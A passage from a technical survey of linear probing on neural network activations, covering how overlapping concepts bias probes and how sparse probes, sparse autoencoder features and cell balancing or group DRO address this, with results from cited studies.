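Some datasets have many examples in one minority cell and none in the other. For example, a researcher may find many men without neckties but no women with them. The feature-strength study tested this case by adding one minority cell, labelled by the weaker feature, and testing on the cell still missing. The added cell moved nearly every result towards the intended feature, typically by 10 to 20 nats, and the classifier got the missing cell right in 69% of cases. The classifier failed systematically when the original strength gap was above about 12.7 nats. Most failures involved safety-related features such as lying, and the added cell made almost no difference when the competing feature was leetspeak.

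The additive model shows why a large gap is a problem. Suppose all the positives are men in neckties, and half the negatives are men and half women. The difference-in-means probe is then *u* + 0.5*v*. If *u* and *v* are perpendicular, it classifies the average woman in a necktie correctly only if *v* is less than about 1.15 times as long as *u*. With little noise, a max-margin probe would do better because the negatives nearest to men in neckties would be men without them, so the probe could use the necktie direction alone.

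Leaving out the women can be better. Men with neckties and men without them differ in only one of the two concepts, so δ is zero and the difference in means is *u*. Zaigrajew and colleagues built their Waterbirds CAVs this way. The resulting direction should also work on women if neckties shift women's activations in the same way and *u* and *v* do not overlap much.

Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, compared these designs directly. They trained a small recurrent network to classify the sentiment of film reviews, with the word "film" as the competing feature. The test reviews all contained "film" and had the sentiment that never appeared with "film" in training.

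| Training reviews | Accuracy on the missing cell |
|---|---|
| Two cells, with "film" and sentiment completely confounded | 19.7% |
| Two cells, with no review containing "film" | 84% |
| Three cells | 30.1% |

Adding reviews to the second design lowered accuracy by more than 50 points, even though the rule the network had already learned would have classified the new reviews correctly. The same happened in CelebA with a network trained to recognise men. It was right on 75% of blond men after training only on people who weren't blond, and on 60% after the researchers added blond women to the training data.

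Dasgupta and colleagues found no such drop for a linear classifier on artificial data, but the two features in that data were equally strong, so their results don't rule out the failures that the additive model predicts when the competing concept is much stronger. If examples exist in all four cells, a researcher can balance the cells instead of choosing between these designs.

Varying the competing feature may work better for deception than the third-cell results suggest. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that adding training examples in four writing styles produced probes that also worked on unseen styles.

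### Chance overlap when positives are few

Two unrelated concepts can also overlap completely by chance. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, consider an irrelevant yes-or-no feature that half of all examples have. The probability that all *n* positives have it is 2⁻ⁿ, and the probability that they all lack it is the same, so the feature takes a single value across the positives with probability

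2 × 2⁻ⁿ = 2^(1−*n*).

An irrelevant feature that is present in half of all examples may, by chance, have the same value in every positive example. This is certain with one positive, and has a probability of 1 in 16 with five and 1 in 512 with ten. But an activation may reflect many irrelevant features. Among 1,000 independent ones, we should expect about two to have the same value in all ten positives. With 20 positives, the expected number falls to 0.002.

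Negatives can show that such a feature is not a perfect predictor, because about half of them will have it too. However, adding more negatives does not remove the overlap, since δ stays at 0.5 if all the positives and half the negatives have the feature. Some misleading features, such as a copyright tag on photographs from one source, may also be so rare among the negatives that even a large number of negatives provides little evidence against the feature.

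Smaller chance gaps are common. If half of all examples have an irrelevant feature, its δ varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.16 when there are ten positives and a very large number of negatives. With 100 positives, the standard deviation falls to 0.05. Each gap adds a small component along an irrelevant direction to a difference-in-means probe, and these components can add up to a large error.

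Training accuracy gives no warning of this. In *Probing the Probes*, logistic regression perfectly separated the training examples for all 148 concepts.

Hackstein and Bender tested the effect of extra negatives on images of tissue with and without tumours. They used 100 positives, 90% of them from one hospital, which supplied only 10% of the negatives. The classifier's average accuracy across the four combinations of tumour status and hospital was lowest with equal numbers of positives and negatives. It rose when they added a moderate number of negatives and fell again at 30 negatives per positive. The gap δ between those two shares was 0.8 throughout, so the initial improvement must have come from something other than a weaker correlation, such as better-learned features. They trained whole networks, whereas a probe on frozen activations cannot improve the features it reads.

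Their remedy is to generate counterexamples. An algorithm alters an image just enough to change the classifier's decision, and an expert then labels the result. If the expert's label has not changed, the classifier must have relied on something irrelevant, and the altered image is added to the training data to correct it. With 100 smiling or unsmiling faces in the rarer class and 1,000 in the other, the method raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 78% to 90%. The researcher doesn't need to know the misleading feature in advance. However, the "expert" in these experiments was another classifier, trained on the kind of plentiful, well-balanced data that researchers lack when positives are rare.

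## Sparse probes and sparse features

Researchers who cannot get enough counterexamples can use a sparse probe, which is restricted to a few neurons or features. If one neuron responds to neckties and another to men, a probe limited to one neuron cannot combine the two. Researchers can also check such a probe by looking at which inputs activate its neuron.

### What sparsity assumes

The idea works only if each concept has a few neurons or features of its own. Whether a concept has its own neurons depends partly on where in the network the activations are taken. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) probed activations taken just after a nonlinear function that acts on each neuron separately. Such a function somewhat favors aligning concepts with single neurons. The residual stream, the running total of layer outputs that many probes read, passes through no such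 function, so there is little reason to expect a concept to occupy only a few of its neurons.

Gurnee and colleagues looked for more than 100 properties of text in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the middle layers, they found neurons that seemed dedicated to one property, such as whether the text is Python code. In the early layers, the models represented compound words like "social security" through combinations of neurons that each responded to many unrelated phrases. The researchers could not show conclusively that any neuron responds to only one property.

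Other results suggest that many concepts are spread across many neurons. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) trained part-of-speech classifiers on small sets of neurons from the language model BERT. Classifiers trained on 100 randomly picked neurons were 92% accurate, compared with 95 to 98% for 100 neurons picked by one of four ranking methods. The researchers suspect that classifiers with this many inputs can memorise the task, but the result would also make sense if most neurons carried some information about parts of speech.

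In image networks, Konz and colleagues could detect snakes and their texture boundary with sparse probes, but much less accurately than with dense ones. Almost all the training images that most influenced the sparse snake probes had a honeycomb-like texture resembling snake scales, unlike those that most influenced the dense probe. Sparsity may therefore have made the probe rely more on a texture that accompanies snakes.

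Sparsity cannot separate two concepts that share the same neurons. Suppose A raises both of two neurons by 0.7, while B raises the first by 1.4 and lowers the second by 1.4. Adding the two neurons cancels B and leaves only the signal for A, but either neuron alone responds twice as strongly to B as to A.

### L1, elastic-net and k-sparse probes

Sparse probes are usually logistic regressions with an extra penalty or constraint on the weights:

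- L1 (also called the lasso): minimise loss + λ₁ Σ|*w*ⱼ|
- Elastic net: minimise loss + λ₁ Σ|*w*ⱼ| + λ₂ Σ*w*ⱼ²
- *k*-sparse: minimise loss with at most *k* nonzero weights

The L1 penalty sets weights to exactly zero because its slope stays at λ₁ however small the weight is. A neuron stays out of the probe unless using it would reduce the loss faster than the penalty grows. A squared penalty's slope approaches zero as the weight does, so the penalty shrinks weights but rarely removes them.

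Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, used the elastic net to find neurons for grammatical properties in translation and language models. They ranked the neurons by the size of their weights and kept the top ones that together made up a set share of the total weight. On English parts of speech, their chosen penalties lowered accuracy only from 94.0% to 93.4%. An L1 penalty 100 times as strong, with no squared penalty, lowered it to 82.8%.

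A *k*-sparse probe sets the number of neurons directly, but finding the best ones is hard because there are about 75 million ways to choose even three neurons from 768. Gurnee and colleagues used an exact solver for small *k*. For larger *k*, they trained a probe, kept the neurons with the largest weights, and repeated this with fewer neurons each time. To save computation, both methods started from a shortlist of the neurons whose average activation differed most between positives and negatives.

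The researchers argue that a probe with so few weights has little capacity to memorise patterns that merely correlate with the concept. This addresses the memorisation that control tasks detect, but the probe can still select a neuron that responds to an overlapping concept without memorising anything. They recognise this problem in their advice on probe sets. A probe for "politician" may find a neuron for political content in general if the negatives are other people, or a neuron for people if the negatives are random words.

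Precision and recall can help reveal such a mismatch. If a probe identifies nearly all politicians but also many other inputs, its neuron may represent something broader or respond to several unrelated things. If the probe has few false positives but misses many politicians, the neuron may represent something narrower. These checks only work if the test set includes the other inputs that the neuron may respond to.

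### Why L1 picks one of several correlated neurons

Suppose two neurons are exact copies and the best probe needs a total weight of 1 across them. The L1 penalty is the same for weights of 1 and 0, 0.5 and 0.5, or any other nonnegative split, so the objective doesn't determine which neuron the probe uses. Real neurons are never exact copies, but a small incidental difference between them can determine the choice. If the second neuron is otherwise identical but its values are 10% larger, L1 puts all the weight on it, because a smaller weight on that neuron produces the same scores.

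The elastic net's squared penalty favours sharing weight between similar neurons. For two exact copies, the sum of squared weights is 1 if one neuron has all the weight and 0.5 if they share it equally. With the 10% difference, a squared penalty alone would give them weights of about 0.45 and 0.50. Dalvi and colleagues preferred the elastic net because they expected some properties to have a single dedicated neuron and others a group of neurons. Because an L1 penalty doesn't favour sharing, a neuron missing from an L1 probe may carry as much information as one that the probe uses.

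Keeping correlated neurons together helps when they are correlated because they represent the same concept. But a neuron for neckties and a neuron for men may also be correlated, because the people wearing neckties in the photographs are mostly men. The penalty doesn't distinguish between these cases. In the second case, L1 may choose the wrong neuron, while the elastic net is more likely to keep both and produce a probe that mixes the two concepts.

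### Choosing between two neurons

The choice of neuron can also depend on units of measurement. In the earlier probe set of 450, 50, 50 and 450 examples, δ is 0.8. Neuron 1 rises by 1 when A is present, neuron 2 rises by 2 when B is present, and both have noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. We want the single best neuron for A.

The mean activation of neuron 1 is 1.0 higher with A than without it. Neuron 2 does not respond to A, but its mean activation is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 higher with A because B is more common among those examples. A ranking by raw difference in means therefore puts the neuron for B first.

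Dividing by the spread within each class reverses the ranking. For neuron 1, that spread is just the noise, 0.3. For neuron 2, it also includes the variation in B, so it is √(0.3² + 2² × 0.09), or 0.67.

| How the researcher scores a neuron | Neuron 1 (A) | Neuron 2 (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw difference in means | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Divided by the overall standard deviation | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Divided by the within-class standard deviation | 3.3 | 2.4 |
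| Raw difference, with equal weight on every cell | 1.0 | 0 |

The second row corresponds to standardising each neuron before fitting a probe, which Sajjad and colleagues relate to neurons varying by very different amounts in different layers. Standardising also changes which neuron an L1 probe selects first. On the raw activations, with the loss averaged over examples, any λ₁ between about 0.16 and 0.40 gives a probe that uses only neuron 2, whereas on standardised activations neuron 1 enters first as λ₁ is lowered.

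A one-neuron probe that uses neuron 1 is right 95% of the time in every cell. One that uses neuron 2 is right on nearly all examples in the majority cells and wrong on nearly all in the minority cells, which gives 90% overall. The linear discriminant uses both neurons and scores 97% overall but, as calculated earlier, only 72% in the minority cells. So sparsity helps here if the probe uses neuron 1, but a researcher who chose *k* by accuracy on held-out data with the same skew would choose two neurons and lose that benefit.

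Dividing by the spread does not fully solve the problem either. If neuron 1 had noise of 0.45, its score in the third row would fall to 2.2, below neuron 2's 2.4. Neuron 2 would then be the better predictor of A in this probe set, so any method that selects for prediction should choose it. Only the score in the last row removes B's advantage altogether, and computing it requires examples in every cell.

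Fan and colleagues compared six ways of ranking neurons and found that the best shared more than 60% of their top neurons. Ranking by difference in means agreed most with the others. They treat agreement between methods as a sign that a neuron is informative, but on a skewed probe set, several methods can agree on a neuron for the overlapping concept instead of the target concept.

### Penalties on groups of units

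If a researcher knows that certain units belong together, a penalty can select them as a set. The group lasso adds up the lengths of the weight vectors for each group *g*, and the sparse group lasso adds an L1 term to keep only some units within a chosen group:

group lasso: Σ ‖*w*_g‖

sparse group lasso: Σ (‖*w*_g‖ + μ Σ|*w*ⱼ|), where the inner sum covers the units *j* in group *g*

Rao, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Classification with Sparse Overlapping Groups*, illustrate the difference with ten weights in two groups of five, using μ = 1:

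| Nonzero weights | Group lasso | L1 | Sparse group lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 in the first group, 7 in the second | 12.0 | 14 | 26.0 |
| 2, 5, 2, 4 and 5, all in the first group | 8.6 | 18 | 26.6 |
| 3, 4 and 7, all in the first group | 8.6 | 14 | 22.6 |

The L1 penalty is the same for the first and third rows, and the group lasso penalty is the same for the second and third. The combined penalty favors using a few units from one group.

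Units can also belong to several groups, in which case Rao and colleagues write the weights as a sum of vectors, one per group, and use the smallest penalty that any such sum gives. Suppose units 3, 5 and 7 each have a weight of 1, and the groups contain units 1–4, 3–7 and 7–10. Assigning each unit to a different group gives a penalty of 3 + 3μ, while assigning all three to the middle group gives √3 + 3μ, or about 1.7 + 3μ. The penalty therefore favours assigning all three units to one group.

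Groups can also span several labels. Suppose a group consists of one neuron's weights in all the probes. Using the neuron for one label with a weight of 1 gives a penalty of 1, and using it for a second label with the same weight raises the penalty only to √2, an increase of about 0.41. Probes for different labels will therefore tend to share neurons. That makes sense for labels with common content, such as lies about different topics, but we want to avoid it for labels like "necktie" and "man".

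Rao and colleagues developed a looser version for brain scans, in which the same region tends to matter in different people but the exact location varies. They group nearby locations across people, and each person's classifier can use different locations within a chosen group. With this method, the probes for "necktie" and "man" could use different units from the same set.

Well-chosen groups of units reduce the number of examples needed. Rao and colleagues prove bounds that, leaving out constants, grow as *k*(log *K* + *L*) for the group lasso and *kl* log *p* for L1, where *k* of the *K* groups matter, each group has *L* units, *l* units matter in each relevant group, and *p* is the total number of units. With 1,000 units in 100 groups, two of which matter, this gives about 29 for the group lasso and 138 for L1 if all ten units in each relevant group matter. If only one does, the group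 lasso stays at 29 and L1 falls to 14, so the L1 bound is smaller. These bounds concern how well the classifier recovers the weights that best predict the label. On a skewed probe set, those weights still include some for B.

### Sparse autoencoder features as inputs

If neurons mix concepts, researchers can try a different set of units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) converts an activation *h* into a long list of nonnegative numbers *f*, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the activation from them:

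*f* = ReLU(*W*_enc(*h* − *b*) + *c*)

*ĥ* = *W*_dec *f* + *b*

The first step is the encoder and the second is the decoder. In the standard version, training minimises ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ*f*ᵢ, so the SAE must reconstruct the activation while using few of its units, called latents. When a latent is active, it adds its decoder direction to the reconstruction. A probe can then use a few latents instead of neurons.

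An SAE trains without labels, usually on a large body of general text, so skew in the probe's dataset cannot affect the SAE's latents. It can still lead the probe to choose the wrong latents. Concepts also occur together in the SAE's own training data, which causes several known problems.

In feature splitting, an SAE divides a concept more finely than a researcher wants. Instead of one latent for neckties, it might have separate latents for bow ties, striped ties and school uniforms. A one-latent probe would then miss most neckties. An SAE may also create a latent for a combination, such as "red triangle", in addition to those for "red" and "triangle". This latent represents a cell rather than a concept, so a probe that uses it learns the overlap as a single unit.

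### Absorption

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, describe two further problems. One is absorption, in which a latent for a general concept fails to fire on some specific cases. For example, a latent for US cities may not fire on New York and Detroit, where a latent for the individual city fires instead.

An SAE can lower its sparsity penalty by using one latent to represent two concepts when they occur together. Suppose concepts A and B have perpendicular directions *u* and *v* of length 1, and B never appears without A. With one latent per concept, an input containing both activates two latents at strength 1, for a total of 2. The SAE can instead turn off A's latent whenever B is present and have B's latent add *u* + *v*. Decoder directions usually have length 1, so B's latent needs a strength of √2, which reduces the total to about 1.41 with the same reconstruction.

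Neckties and men nearly fit this pattern, because almost all the neckties in the invented photographs are on men. An SAE trained on similar data might have a "man" latent that does not activate on men in neckties, and a "necktie" latent whose decoder direction includes "man". A probe for men that used only the "man" latent would then fail on men in neckties, even though men in neckties are a majority cell for the necktie probe.

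### Hedging

Absorption requires the SAE to have latents for both concepts. Chanin and colleagues find that when it has a latent for only one, that latent also includes part of the other concept. They call this hedging. They trained SAEs with a single latent on artificial activations of 50 numbers each, built from two perpendicular concept directions. Concept A was present in 25% of the examples.

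| Relation between the concepts | P(B given A) | P(B given not A) | Effect on the latent for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | No B |
| B only occurs with A | 0.2 | 0 | Some B, about a quarter as much as A |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | Some B, unless the sparsity penalty is high |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | A negative amount of B |

The formula for the difference in means explains most of this. If the latent fires exactly when A is present, the decoder direction that minimises squared error is also *u* + δ*v*, but with δ calculated from the SAE's training data instead of the probe set. In the second row, δ is 0.2. The observed coefficient on *v* is slightly higher, at a quarter, because the trained latent also fires more strongly when B is present. In the last row, δ is −0.1, so the coefficient changes sign. The constant *b* should equal the mean without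 A, which is 0.2*v* in the independent case, as Chanin and colleagues found.

A stronger sparsity penalty helps only when B can appear without A, because including some B then makes the latent fire on more inputs. Including B does not make the latent fire more often if B occurs only with A, or if the latent contains a negative amount of B. With a second latent, the SAE learned both concepts correctly when they were merely correlated, but the second latent led to absorption when B occurred only with A.

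Real SAEs almost certainly have fewer latents than the network has concepts. To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training it, and checked how much the old latents' decoder directions had shifted along the new ones. They subtracted the shift along random directions and compared the result with an SAE trained for equally long without new latents. Hedging was greatest in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it persisted even at 65,536. In one case, a new latent responded to links to style sheets in web pages, and the old latent that changed most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly in such links.

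A wider SAE reduces hedging but makes absorption worse. Matryoshka SAEs require the first few latents to reconstruct the activation by themselves. Those latents act as a narrow SAE, which reduces absorption but makes hedging worse. Chanin and colleagues adjusted how much the narrow levels count during training so that the two errors partly cancelled. In artificial data with one general and three specific concepts, giving the narrow level a quarter of its usual weight produced almost perfect latents. In the language model Gemma-2-2B, a moderate reduction improved several benchmark scores, but no single setting can remove both errors for every concept.

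### SAE probes compared with ordinary probes

Whether these flaws matter in practice depends on how well SAE probes work. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested these probes on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly with the language model Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they chose the 16 or 128 latents with the largest raw difference in means and trained an L1 logistic regression on them. They compared these probes with five kinds of classifier trained on ordinary activations, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and small neural networks.

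To avoid choosing the best method in hindsight, they selected a method for each task by its score on validation data, then measured its AUROC on test data. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options. With up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe scored best on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered the average test score. Adding them gave no meaningful improvement when training examples were scarce or the classes were unequal in size. When some labels were wrong, an SAE probe also did no better on average than logistic regression.

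SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression when the test inputs differed from the training inputs. For example, a single latent used to detect the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French translations, because it responded mainly to the English words.

Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that some latents were misleading correlates, so they had one language model describe the top eight latents for three tasks and another rank the descriptions by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised AUROC on the changed inputs by 0.024 and 0.052 for two of the tasks. They concluded that the third task needed all eight latents. The gains were small compared with the losses from changing the inputs, and they concluded that most of the failure came from latents that did not themselves generalize to the new inputs.

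The most direct test of overlapping concepts used a dataset of human-written and ChatGPT-written text. One SAE latent distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The researchers found that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. When they applied an ordinary logistic regression probe to 2.8 million tokens of general text, it also scored punctuation highest. The SAE made this flaw in the dataset easy to notice, but the researchers could have found it by looking at what the ordinary probe responds to.

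Sparsity helped more clearly when labels were systematically wrong. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. Scored against the corrected labels, the SAE and ordinary probes were about equally accurate across all sentences. On the mislabelled sentences, a single latent that fired on ungrammatical text was the most accurate, followed by a probe with 128 latents and then logistic regression. A probe with only one latent has few parameters with which to fit the labelling errors.

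Some early successes of SAE probes disappeared under stronger comparisons. Taking each latent's maximum over the whole text raised the SAE probes' win rate from 2.2% to 19.6% of tasks. But the rate fell to 8.7% when the researchers also let the ordinary probes combine information from all the tokens.

These results make SAE probes a poor choice for general accuracy. They are weaker evidence about separating concepts, because most of the test sets presumably had the same overlaps as the training sets, and ordinary probes may have been more accurate partly because they used those overlaps. The changed inputs mostly had new languages or altered names and did not reverse a correlation between two labelled concepts.

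### Removing features when two concepts overlap completely

SAE features may be more useful when a person decides which ones to keep. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers to distinguish professors from nurses using biographies from BiasBios. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly. On a balanced test set, the classifier for the small language model Pythia-70M matched gender 87% of the time and profession only 62%.

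Their method, SHIFT, has four steps. The researchers first use gradients to estimate which SAE features throughout the network most affect the classifier's output. They then read examples of text that activate each feature and judge whether the feature is relevant to the task. Next, they set the irrelevant features to zero inside the network. Optionally, they then retrain the classifier on the same biased biographies, using the altered activations.

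They judged 55 of 67 features irrelevant for Pythia, including ones that promote words associated with women, and 43 of 46 for Gemma-2-2B. The table shows accuracy at predicting profession on the balanced test set.

| Method | Pythia, all | Pythia, worst cell | Gemma, all | Gemma, worst cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 18.2% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
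| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 92.9% |
| Affinity to concept vectors | 83.3% | 67.7% | 90.2% | 86.7% |
| Removing neurons | 75.5% | 41.5% | 65.1% | 5.6% |
| Training on balanced labels | 93.0% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 93.1% |

After retraining, SHIFT performed almost as well as a classifier trained on balanced labels, although its training data included no male nurses or female professors. Removing the same number of random features had almost no effect. The labels could not show which concept was intended, so human judgement supplied that information.

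Marks and colleagues couldn't interpret the neurons well enough to choose by hand which ones to remove, so they used the balanced labels to remove those that contributed most to predicting gender. Using these labels should have given this method an advantage, but it still did badly because the removed neurons also helped to predict profession. In these models, the two concepts evidently shared neurons, but the SAE features separated them well enough for this task.

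The method in the fourth row is an alternative to SAEs. It represents each text by its similarity to a set of concept vectors and trains a classifier on those similarities. It beat SHIFT on Gemma before retraining, but not after.

The experiment also made the features easy for people to judge. The researchers who inspected them had built the bias themselves, and language about women is easy to recognise as irrelevant to whether someone is a nurse. A latent for "female nurse" would be harder to judge, because keeping it would preserve the bias and removing it would discard information about profession. SHIFT also depends on the SAE having features for the intended concept. This could be a problem for lying, which was among the weakest features in the study of feature strength.

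### Concepts that need several dimensions

A standard SAE gives each latent one direction, but some concepts need more than one dimension. The months of the year, for example, can be represented as a circle, which needs two. An SAE tends to split such a concept among several latents, so a probe that uses one latent detects only part of it.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, replace single directions with blocks of directions. One of their three designs applies the group lasso's penalty to the SAE's output instead of a probe's weights. It shrinks each block according to its length:

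new block = max(1 − θ/‖*z*_g‖, 0) · *z*_g

where *z*_g is the list of numbers in block *g*. Blocks shorter than θ become zero, while longer ones keep their direction. The length then measures how strongly the concept is present, and the position within the block shows which version of the concept it is.

On artificial activations made by adding points from known shapes, such as circles and spheres, the three designs recovered 93 to 97% of the variance in each shape's contribution. A standard SAE recovered 53%. In the image network DINOv3, blocks used two to four dimensions on average, even when they had 16 available. A single block also detected ImageNet classes better than a single SAE latent did.

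In an older image network, InceptionV1, researchers had found many neurons and SAE latents that each respond to curves at particular angles. One block covered all the angles. A probe for "curve" that used one of those SAE latents would mostly detect curves at the angle that activates the latent most. If curves at that angle often appeared with a particular object in the probe set, the probe could also seem to detect the object.

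However, blocks may merge concepts that occur together. The group penalty for two perpendicular concepts of strength 1 is 2 when each has its own block but only 1.41 when they share one. The same reduction in penalty causes absorption. If neckties and men shared a block, selecting that block would not separate them, though a probe could still do so by reading different directions within it. Fel and colleagues also doubt that blocks suit language models, where they expect concepts to have a different structure.

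## Splitting labels into subclasses

A sparse probe can use only some parts of an activation. Researchers can instead split the examples into subclasses and control how much each subclass counts.

Subclasses come from three sources. Crossing two labels splits "necktie" into neckties on men and neckties on women, which gives the cells used in the earlier sections. Researchers use these cells to balance a probe set. A taxonomy splits "dog" into "bulldog", "spitz" and other breeds, and researchers use it to train one probe per subclass or to sample evenly across subclasses. If nobody has labelled the second concept, an algorithm can look for groups in the activations or in a classifier's mistakes, and researchers use those groups in place of the missing labels.

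### Balancing the cells

If all four cells have equal weight, half the examples with concept A also have B, and so do half the examples without A. The gap δ is then 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the difference-in-means probe no longer contains δ*v*. Unequal weights also give δ = 0 as long as B is as common with A as without it, even if A itself is rare.

Subsampling discards examples until every cell is as small as the smallest one. Reweighting keeps all the examples but gives those in small cells more weight. In the earlier set of 450, 50, 50 and 450 examples, subsampling keeps 50 from each cell, or 200 of 1,000. Reweighting gives each minority example nine times the weight of a majority example, so a small part of the data has a large influence on the result. A standard formula gives the number of equally weighted examples that would be about as informative:

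effective sample size = (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*² = 1,800² / 9,000 = 360

where *w* is the weight of each example. The table shows what this costs a difference-in-means probe in the additive model, with perpendicular concept directions of length 1 and noise of 0.3 in each of 768 dimensions.

| Probe set | Effective sample | Length of random error | Cosine with *u* | Majority cells | Minority cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
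| Unbalanced | 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 98% | 60% |
| Reweighted | 360 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 89% | 89% |
| Subsampled | 200 | 1.18 | 0.65 | 86% | 86% |

The subsampled probe is further from *u* than the unbalanced probe, but it is far more accurate in the minority cells. The unbalanced probe's error lies mostly along *v* and mostly affects those cells. The subsampled probe's error is spread over hundreds of random directions and reduces accuracy somewhat in every cell.

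The smallest cells limit what balancing can achieve. Adding unlimited majority examples would raise the effective sample size from 360 to only 400, while adding 50 examples to each minority cell would raise it to about 650. Only two of the 1,000 invented photographs show a woman in a necktie, so subsampling would keep 8 photographs, and reweighting would give an effective sample size of about 31.

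Reweighting can also stop working when a probe separates its training examples perfectly. An unpenalised logistic regression then tends towards the max-margin direction, which depends on the positions of the examples nearest the boundary and not on their weights. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a linear classifier that has one intended feature, one misleading feature and 1,200 noise features. With ordinary training, the classifier relied on the misleading feature and used the noise features to memorise the minority examples. Subsampling fixed this, but reweighting did so only if training stopped at the right time.

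A penalty on the probe's squared weights ensures that the example weights still affect the trained probe. The penalty also pulls the probe towards the difference in means, which is a drawback on skewed data but does no harm after balancing.

### Minimising the loss of the worst cell

Equal weights do not guarantee equal accuracy, because some cells are harder than others. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, train a classifier to minimise its average loss in whichever cell has the highest loss:

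minimise over classifiers: the maximum over cells of (average loss in the cell)

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) keeps one weight per cell. At each step it raises the weights of cells with high loss, rescales all the weights to sum to 1, and uses them to update the classifier. Sagawa and colleagues prove that if the loss is convex, as it is for logistic regression, training with some fixed set of weights gives the same solution. For a linear probe, group DRO is therefore a way of finding good weights.

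Those weights need not be equal. In the earlier example with *u* and *v* 60 degrees apart, the linear discriminant on equal cells correctly classifies 96% of examples with both concepts or neither, but only 90% of examples with just one. With unlimited data, group DRO would shift weight to the harder cells until the probe pointed along *u* − 0.5*v*, where it is equally accurate in every cell. A discriminant would need a δ of −0.5 to reach that direction. Group DRO optimizes performance on the worst cell, which is a different goal from bringing δ to zero or estimating *u*.

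Sagawa and colleagues also found that group DRO needs regularisation. A large network can fit every training example, which leaves almost no loss in any cell, so reweighting the cells has little effect. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the overlapping concept was sex, ordinary training and group DRO both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. With a much stronger weight penalty, group DRO reached 86.7% and ordinary training fell to 37.8%. A probe with more dimensions than training examples can also fit them all, so it probably needs regularisation too.

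### Refitting the last layer on balanced cells

The closest large body of evidence on balanced probes comes from the last-layer refits of image classifiers mentioned earlier. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* fits the new layer as a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, using equally many held-out images from each cell. The smallest held-out cells contain 133 photographs of waterbirds on land and 182 of blond men, so a balanced subset has only 532 or 728 photographs. The researchers averaged the weights from ten random subsets, which recovers some of the information that a single subset discards.

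On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%, while average accuracy fell from 95.3% to 91.3%. The drops in average accuracy are expected, because the overlapping concept helps on data with the usual skew.

Idrissi and colleagues trained whole networks and tuned each method equally thoroughly. Their worst-group accuracies show smaller gains from balancing:

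| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5% | 79.7% |
| Reweighting | 87.6% | 84.3% |
| Subsampling | 89.1% | 85.6% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% |

Ordinary training does much better here than in the other two studies, largely because Idrissi and colleagues used worst-group accuracy on validation data to choose the settings and decide when to stop training. When they used average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy for the three balancing methods fell by 10 to 17 points, averaged over four datasets. A researcher who has only a few cell labels may therefore gain more by using them to choose between probes than to train one.

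Cell labels seem to matter less when δ is already zero in the held-out data. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) balanced only the classes when refitting the last layer and reached 92.6% on Waterbirds, compared with 92.4% for balanced cells. The held-out Waterbirds images show each kind of bird equally often on land and water, so δ was already zero. On CelebA, whose held-out images are as skewed as the training images, balancing the classes gave 73.7% and balancing the cells gave 87.0%. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, later concluded that refitting works mainly because the held-out data is better balanced across groups.

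### Accurate readouts and concept directions

These experiments show that a linear classifier on frozen activations can often separate two overlapping concepts if every combination of the concepts is equally common in its training data. They don't provide direct evidence about concept directions, because they measure the classifier's accuracy, and a classifier can be accurate even if its weights don't match the concept direction. One could test whether they match by comparing the weights with a known change in activations, such as the change between two images that differ only in the bird, or by using the weights to steer the model.

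The networks had also been trained to predict the same label as the new layer, whereas most probes look for concepts that the network wasn't trained to output. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the usual case with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. An ordinary linear probe on the frozen activations of a CLIP ResNet-50 had a worst-group accuracy of 7.9% on Waterbirds and 11.9% on CelebA, despite average accuracies above 93%. Refitting with balanced cells raised the worst-group figures to 73.2% and 80.0%. Balancing also helps such probes a great deal, although the results are worse than for networks trained on the task.

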